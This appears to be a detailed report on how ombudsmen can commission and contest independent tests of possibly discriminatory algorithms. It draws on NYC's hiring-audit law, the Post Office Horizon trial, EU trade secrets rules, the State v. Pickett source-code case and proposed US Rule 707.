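New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion software audited every year by an independent auditor. The employer or the software company chooses and pays the auditor, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law does not require an audit for age or disability bias. It also sets no maximum gap between groups, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software.

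The law bars auditors who helped to develop or use the software, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the software company. But an auditor who meets that standard can still hope that the client will hire them again next year. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) mentions other common difficulties for auditors, including restricted access to data and disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor.

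An early study, *Null Compliance* by Wright and colleagues (2024), looked at 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, believes the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

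In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test questions about such software, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right office.

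Such audits are of limited use to an oversight body. A published summary may justify opening an inquiry, but it covers the groups and measures the law prescribes, often for many employers at once. It may so contain little information about the decision in the complaint.

### The intermediary's work

An expert intermediary helps the oversight body stay in charge of the test. The intermediary might be a statistician on the staff, an academic on a short contract, or a team of lawyers and engineers like Upstart's monitor. An outside academic, Cynthia Liem, supervised DUO's internal investigation, and a 16-member council commented on the plans and on Algorithm Audit's interim findings. At its first meeting, the council objected that none of its members had expertise in diversity and inclusion, and DUO recruited some who did.

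In Ms A's case, the intermediary would start by asking her when each check began, what had changed in her household, job or address shortly before, and whether the officers mentioned a reason. The intermediary would also ask whether she wants an apology, a correction to her file, or an end to the checks. If her answers show that every check followed a change of address, the tester should look at how the system treats people who move.

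The intermediary then helps the lawyer draft the test question and asks the tester, before work begins, which figures would answer it. A good way to find misunderstandings is to fill in the results table with invented numbers and ask the person who will decide the complaint what they would conclude. If that person wants to know something the table does not show, the tester can still add it.

During the test, the intermediary checks choices that an engineer may consider routine. Suppose the engineer deletes claims with an incomplete address history. This removes 40 people from Group A, 25 of whom the system had flagged, and 20 people from Group B, two of whom it had flagged. Group A's flag rate falls from 15% to 9.7% while Group B's stays at 10%, so the gap nearly disappears. The intermediary can discover this without reading the code by asking how many people the engineer removed from each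 group and how many of them the system had flagged.

Finally, the intermediary explains the result to the ombudsman in language that stays close to the counts. The intermediary might say, "The system picked 15 in every 100 claimants from Ms A's minority and 10 in every 100 from the majority. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. We cannot tell from these figures why it picked Ms A." The tester should check this wording, because simplifying too much can introduce mistakes.

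### Contract terms that protect independence

Independence depends partly on the tester's character, but a contract can remove some of the pressure. The ombudsman could include these terms:

1. **Client.** The tester works for the ombudsman and sends all results there first. If the agency has to pay, it pays the ombudsman, who pays the tester.
2. **Fee.** The fee does not depend on the result. The ombudsman keeps a small reserve for follow-up questions, such as why staff selected more people from one group than the scores would explain.
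3. **Other work.** The tester declares any work for the agency or the software company in the past three years, and accepts none for two years after the report.
4. **Method.** The ombudsman and the tester sign and date the method before the tester sees any outcome data. The report lists every later change and gives the results both with and without it.
5. **Missing evidence.** The report lists every document, record or test run that the tester requested and did not get.
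6. **Draft.** Ms A and the agency receive the draft on the same day and have 15 working days to point out factual errors. Neither can veto or rewrite a finding. The tester publishes their comments and its replies with the report.
7. **Secrets.** The agency may ask the ombudsman to remove personal data or genuine trade secrets from the public version. The ombudsman decides, and the report shows where something is missing.
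8. **Publication.** The tester may publish the report, the program and the group totals once the ombudsman has decided the complaint, or after 12 months if there is no decision.
9. **Ending the contract.** If the ombudsman ends the contract early, the tester hands over the work done so far and may publicly state that the contract ended.

Some testers will want a broader right to publish, and some respondents will accept a voluntary test only if the results stay confidential. The ombudsman might agree to delay publication in exchange for access, but should not agree to keep an unfavourable result secret permanently, because the agency could then commission a second test and publish only that one.

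Seeing a draft is not in itself improper. The Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) received the results of Algorithm Audit's second study before the final report, according to its internal memo *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024). But one side could see the draft early and negotiate changes that the other never learns about, so the sixth term gives both parties the same draft on the same day.

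### Should governments build shared testing facilities?

At a workshop in May 2025, Milla Vidina of Equinet, the network of equality bodies, called on each government to set up a public facility that tests algorithms for regulators, equality bodies, academics and civil society. Vidina named PEReN as the model and knew of no other public facility like it, according to Digital Watch's *Workshop 1* (2025). On this view, equality bodies should contribute their knowledge of law and human rights without having to become technical experts.

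There is a strong case for a shared testing facility, because an equality body may need only one or two tests a year, too few to keep a good engineer busy. A shared facility could reuse its programs, keep a record of which respondents had supplied bad data, and build secure connections to the statistics office once instead of for every case. Part of this already exists in the Netherlands. The statistics office, the government's economic research bureau and the agency that pays unemployment benefits have worked on a tool that links an agency's data to records such as migration background, and have tried it on one of the benefits agency's systems.

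There are several arguments against a shared testing facility. If it sat inside a ministry, it would be testing the government's own systems, perhaps including those of the ministry that sets its budget. It would also have a queue. Ten engineers working in pairs, with each test taking three months, could complete about 20 tests a year, shared among all the country's regulators, and a large consumer scandal might push Ms A's complaint to the back of the queue. If every authority relied on the same laboratory, a mistake in its standard method would affect all of them. The engineers would also still need legal access to any system they tested.

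Cost is a more basic objection. Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that building, running and checking an algorithm properly takes so many experts that other ways of preventing fraud might be more efficient. If so, a government that provides free testing is subsidising systems that agencies would otherwise find too expensive.

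On balance, Equinet's proposal makes sense if the facility has a statute that protects it from ministers, as statistics offices often do, and reserves part of its time for rights bodies. Small countries could share a facility. Each oversight body would still need at least one person who can tell whether the facility has answered the right question.

### Help from software and AI models

Some of the work no longer requires a programmer. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, have published a free web application that looks for groups a system may be treating differently, without needing data on ethnic origin. It groups people with similar characteristics into clusters and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the system's results vary most. It then uses a separate part of the data to check whether the results for the most unusual cluster really differ from those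 for everyone else.

The researchers tried the method on DUO's risk scores for nearly 299,000 students. The cluster with the highest share of high-risk students had more vocational students and more students who lived near their parents. Both traits were more common among students with a non-European migration background. DUO's profile gave extra points for these traits, so the result largely reproduced the profile's own rules. Only the statistics office's data could show which ethnic groups the rules affected. The tool can help an ombudsman decide what to test, but it cannot replace the comparison between groups.

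General-purpose AI models can take on more of the technical work. An ombudsman's caseworker could ask one to look for gaps in the draft terms of reference, write a program that recalculates the intervals in a report, or suggest questions for the tester. The caseworker should give the model group totals rather than claimants' files, unless the office has a secure system for personal data. It is also sensible to try the program first on invented figures with a known answer, and to avoid a model made by the company under investigation.

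An AI model given only the agency's spreadsheet cannot detect that the agency left out last year's cancelled checks. A person has to visit the office, ask the staff how they really choose claims, and notice when the answer doesn't match the manual. People also have to listen to Ms A, choose the comparison group and the measure, decide which secrets to protect, and sign the report. If the agency challenges the result, the tester must be able to defend every choice behind it, including those an AI model suggested.

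## How can the parties contest a test result?

Ms A may think the tester missed something, and the agency may think the tester made a mistake. Neither can show what is wrong with the test from the final percentages alone, so the ombudsman should give both sides the material to check the report, and enough time to do so, before relying on it.

### What each side needs

| Material | What a party can check with it |
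|---|---|
| The test question, with any later changes | Whether the tester answered what the ombudsman asked |
| The method | Whether the tester's choices were reasonable, for example about incomplete records |
| The data, or a protected way to inspect them | Whether the counts are right and whose cases are missing |
| The system version and its settings | Whether the tester ran the system that picked Ms A |
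| The code of the analysis | Whether the calculation matches the description in the report |
| Time to respond | Whether an expert reaches the same result |

The analysis code is the program the tester wrote to calculate the figures. It is separate from the software company's code, so trade secrets are rarely a reason to withhold it. One line of it can remove every claim with an incomplete address history, which in an earlier example made the gap between the groups almost disappear. An expert with the program and the data can restore those claims and repeat the calculation in minutes.

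The agency already holds the data, but Ms A should not receive the benefit files of 1,300 neighbours. Her expert can work on a computer the ombudsman controls, using records with codes in place of names, and take away only totals.

Ms A probably has no expert, while the agency can call on the software company's engineers. The ombudsman could pay a statistician to spend two days checking the draft report for her. The expert intermediary can explain the report to her but works for the ombudsman, so someone else should argue her side.

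If the agency responds with its own test, it should hand over the same material. A company may be entitled to keep an audit by its lawyers confidential, a problem that could arise in *Mobley v. Workday*. If it does keep the audit confidential, it should not quote the favourable parts.

### From draft report to final finding

1. The tester sends both sides the draft, as the contract requires, together with the material in the table.
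2. Each side comments within the contract's 15 working days. A comment should identify the figure or choice in dispute, propose an alternative and estimate how far the result would change.
3. Each side receives the other's comments and has five working days to reply.
4. The tester corrects undisputed errors. The tester and any experts for the parties then meet without lawyers and sign a joint statement of what they agree on, where they disagree and why.
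5. The ombudsman orders a retest if a remaining dispute could change the outcome and a new run could settle it.
6. The ombudsman sends both sides a provisional finding, so that they can comment on the law and on any justification for the gap.
7. The ombudsman issues the final finding and gives reasons for each technical dispute that affected it.

Suppose the agency objects that 10 of the 60 flags in Group A and 22 of the 90 in Group B were picked at random rather than by score. The agency is right, so the tester removes those flags and recalculates the rates, which doesn't require a retest. The flag rates fall to 12.5% and 7.6%, but the gap is still about 5 percentage points and the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.65.

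Suppose instead the agency objects that a faulty data transfer in the week of the test wrongly raised the scores of 15 flagged people in Group A and five in Group B. Without those flags, the rates would be 11.3% and 9.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, which is below the 1.25 in the decision rule. If all 20 people had correct claims, the false positive rates would also be equal. This objection could change the outcome, so the tester should restore the correct data and rerun all 1,300 claims. Deleting the 20 flags would not be enough, because the fault may also have lowered other people's scores.

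The same decision rule applies to the retest, and the final report should give both sets of results. Otherwise the losing side could keep asking for new runs until one suited it.

If the experts still disagree, the ombudsman deciding the complaint has to choose between them. A rerun settles a dispute about arithmetic, and the agency's records may settle one about dates. If the dispute is about method, such as how to handle people with missing data, the ombudsman has to judge the reasons each expert gives. The ombudsman can put one narrow question to a third expert, but should not simply side with the majority. If two reasonable methods lead to different outcomes, the side with the burden of proof loses the point. If neither side has that burden, the result is inconclusive.

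### The Post Office Horizon trial

The 2019 trial over Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, shows how a judge can decide between technical experts, although Horizon was not AI. The Post Office introduced Horizon in its British branches in 2000 and held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. Some sub-postmasters went to prison. In a group lawsuit, sub-postmasters argued that the software was unreliable and had produced false shortfalls.

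In *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited*, the court ordered the two sides' senior barristers in March 2018 to try to agree on the technical issues, and they settled on 15 (Fraser, 2019). The first issue included whether bugs had the "potential" to cause shortfalls. At the trial, the Post Office treated this as the much narrower question of whether bugs had actually caused shortfalls in the claimants' own accounts. Fraser, the judge, kept to the agreed wording. An ombudsman could avoid such an argument by having both sides write down, before the test, what they think each possible result would prove.

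Jason Coyne, the sub-postmasters' IT expert, and Robert Worden, the Post Office's, signed four joint statements. The *Third Joint Statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden* (2019) lists their agreements and disagreements issue by issue. The second contained a table of bugs with each expert's opinion. A barrister told the judge near the end of the trial that without it they would have been digging through "interminable reports", according to the transcript in Opus 2's *Horizons Issues* (2019).

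Much of that table came from records the Post Office had not wanted to disclose. Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, kept a Known Error Log. The Post Office told the court that the log was irrelevant and outside its control, although its contract gave it a right to Fujitsu's records. The Post Office's barrister then suggested letting Coyne inspect the log. Both experts found bugs through the entries, which Worden called "a rich source of evidence". The entries also led Coyne to a second set of records, more than 218,000 of which arrived two weeks before the experts' reports were due. About 5,000 more log entries, which Fujitsu had said it had not kept, followed in October 2019, three months after the last hearing.

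Ms A's ombudsman should therefore ask for the list of known faults at the start, even if the software company holds it. If the agency says it cannot get the list, the ombudsman should read the contract.

An interruption in the trial gave the two experts almost 11 weeks between most of the witnesses' evidence and their own, and the judge, Fraser, also considered how each had used that time to help the court. He generally preferred Coyne's evidence. Worden had estimated statistically how rarely bugs would affect a branch's accounts, but Fraser thought the assumptions behind the estimate were unsound. He ruled that the older version of Horizon had not been remotely robust.

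People without technical training can assess experts in much the same way, by asking whether an expert looked at the original records or only at summaries, which assumptions affect the result most, and what the expert conceded when new evidence appeared. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who were the sub-postmasters' barristers, drew a similar lesson in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, saying that a party needs a realistic case and careful evidence. The trial took about 20 days of hearings, but an ombudsman can use the list of issues and the joint statements without the rest of the trial procedure.

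### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. After Parliament abolished that requirement, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge the Post Office's Horizon accounting system needed evidence of faults, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it.

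In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of Horizon convictions, but it left in place the presumption that computers work correctly. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming that presumption in criminal cases. The law may have changed since then, so anyone who wants to rely on the presumption would need to check.

The presumption does little to help the agency in Ms A's case anyway, because the agency's system may be working exactly as the software company designed it and still pick members of her minority too often.

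### Trade secrets in European law

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. It also covers information that fundamental rights bodies obtain under Article 77. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must delete the data when it is no longer needed. The article limits what authorities may do with confidential information, but does not entitle a company to withhold it from them.

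It makes an exception where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It does not specify how a complainant can answer secret evidence, so the ombudsman has to turn to national procedure. Most of the results should raise no secrecy problem, since a flag rate of 15%, for example, does not show how the software calculates a score.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a complainant's own access to information about her score in the case of the Austrian woman who could not get a €10 phone contract. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the woman needed the data used about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have had to list scores it had calculated in the same way over about a year.

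In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the person affected must be able to understand the explanation she is owed, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough on its own. The Court said it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A reconstruction of Ms A's score could show this, for example by establishing that the system would not have picked her without the duplicate debt.

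An explanation can still be false, and the Viennese court suspected that this one was. Checking it may require trade secrets or other people's data, which the company must then show to the data protection authority or a court. Because that body must weigh each case separately, Austria could not keep a law that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The process was slow, as an Austrian court had already ruled in the complainant's favour more than five years earlier, in October 2019.

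The right to this explanation covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Ms A's agency could argue that picking someone for a check is not such a decision. Her ombudsman may also lack the powers of a data protection authority, so the two offices might have to work together.

The Court of Justice also cites an EU rule for trade secret lawsuits, which an ombudsman could copy where national law allows. Under this rule, a court can restrict documents and hearings to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers, and publish a version of its decision without the secrets. Ms A's expert might inspect the protected material after signing a confidentiality agreement. Ms A should still receive a summary of anything in the material that counts against her.

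### Source code in *State v. Pickett*

Corey Pickett faced a murder charge after a 2017 shooting in New Jersey. Some of the DNA on a gun and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so the prosecution used TrueAllele, a program for difficult DNA mixtures. Before the judge decided whether to admit the result, the defence asked for the program's source code.

The company first offered to let the expert inspect the code under supervision on a company computer. The expert could take notes only by hand and would have to accept automatic liability of $1 million for a breach. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading the code's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

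In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ordered the release of the code under a protective order, which limits who may see material and what they may do with it. The defence was also entitled to test records, bug reports and change logs. A defendant who wants such access must show a particular need for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case.

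The prosecution relied heavily on published studies, but Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed ones. None examined whether the code carried out the method correctly. An organisation supporting the defence added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study.

The court cited errors in STRmix, a rival program, as a reason to inspect code, but this argument is weaker than it looks because, as the judges acknowledged, testing had revealed those errors first. The makers of STRmix (2021) complained that some briefs in the case contained incorrect statements about their program. The omissions that the audit of FST found are a better argument for reading code. The New Jersey appeals court later extended defendants' access to cover information about face recognition (White 2023, *NJ Appellate Decision*).

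In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to give another defendant access to the code of TrueAllele, a program that had produced strong evidence that his DNA was on a gun. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), Judge Bove noted that the defence already had the program's algorithm and a log of changes to the code. The defence could also have run the program on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. One of its experts had seen the code in an earlier case but did not link any particular error in it to the evidence.

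New Jersey's judges decided what the defence could inspect before a hearing on reliability, while the federal judges decided whether the evidence was reliable enough to put before a jury. But the courts also disagreed about how far testing a program can replace reading its code. The New Jersey court has the better argument for DNA software, because nobody knows the correct figure for a real mixture. In Ms A's case, officers can establish which claims are correct, so a working copy, enough claims to test and a change log should usually be sufficient.

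Under either approach, a party asking for access to code has a much stronger case if it identifies a specific fault, such as "Version 4.1 has counted some debts twice since March", than if it says only that all software has bugs.

### Rules 702 and 707 in the United States

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the court, is based on enough facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Judges consider, among other things, whether others can test the method, how often it goes wrong and whether specialists accept it. The evidence does not have to be correct to be admitted. Bove left the remaining objections to TrueAllele for cross-examination.

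A tester who measured an employer's rejection rates with a reliable method could still fail this standard by running the wrong version of the software, because the method would not have been reliably applied to the case.

A party might also submit an AI system's analysis without calling anyone to defend it. Proposed Rule 707, as quoted by Law360, would make such evidence meet Rule 702's requirements, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Another objection, from a statement in the packet for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), was that judges would have to adapt rules written for human experts to machines.

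In June 2026 the committee that oversees the federal court rules sent proposed Rule 707 back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn. The rule is therefore not law in late 2026, but an ombudsman can still adopt its sensible central idea and refuse to rely on any analysis, by a person or an AI model, unless somebody is available to answer questions about it.

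### Does disclosure help respondents prepare for the next test?

A company can use some disclosures to score higher on the next test without treating anyone better, so the tester holds back half the test cases for a retest. After the test, the company should still get the cases that were used, so that it can check the marking.

The argument is much weaker for the rest of the material. Ms A's agency cannot prepare for a comparison of past flag rates, because the flags are already in its records. It could try to improve future figures by flagging fewer people from her minority, which may be what the ombudsman wants. It could also cheat by changing the system only in her district, or by flagging more people in the majority whose claims are obviously correct. The ombudsman can guard against both by choosing a different district for the next test and by checking precision as well as flag rates.

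Keeping the whole method secret would do more harm. The agency could not correct an honest mistake by the tester, and a court might overturn the finding because the agency had no fair chance to answer it. Anyone who withholds test material should have to say which future test its release would spoil.

The agency may also object that publishing its selection rules would help people cheat. That can justify leaving some details out of the public report, but not withholding them from an expert who has promised confidentiality.

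### When the system changes during the dispute

The agency may want to replace the system before the ombudsman has finished. The agency should not have to keep using a faulty system to preserve evidence, but it should make a complete copy before changing anything. As Cen and colleagues note, updating or retiring a model can prevent anyone from examining the version that caused the complaint.

The ombudsman's first letter should ask the agency to keep:

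- the model, its decision threshold and other settings, and the supporting software needed to run it
- claimants' data as they stood on the date of each decision, with the resulting scores and flags
- the change log, the list of known faults and earlier test results
- instructions to staff and records of what officers did after a flag
- for a chatbot, its standing instructions, the documents it could search and the original conversations, because it may answer differently next time

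The tester has to keep the test cases, the analysis code and the raw results as well.

Before switching the old system off, the agency should check that the copy works by running 50 logged decisions through it while the tester watches, and comparing the scores. If the software company hosts the model, the agency should forward the request to keep the old version the same day and ask for a written answer. If the company refuses, the tester should run the most important tests while the old version is still available.

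Privacy law may require the agency to delete old claims, so the agency should ask the data protection authority how to keep a restricted copy until the complaint and any appeal are over. Article 78's duty to delete does not apply while an authority still needs the data for the case.

If the agency destroys evidence after receiving the letter, the ombudsman can usually count that against the agency. If the evidence was deleted earlier under an ordinary schedule, the ombudsman has weaker grounds for doing so and may have to rely on logs and letters.

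With both versions available, the tester can run them on the same 1,300 claims. Suppose the old version flags 60 people in Group A, and the new version flags 45 of them and no one else in the group. The agency can then start by reviewing the files of the 15 people whom only the old version flagged.
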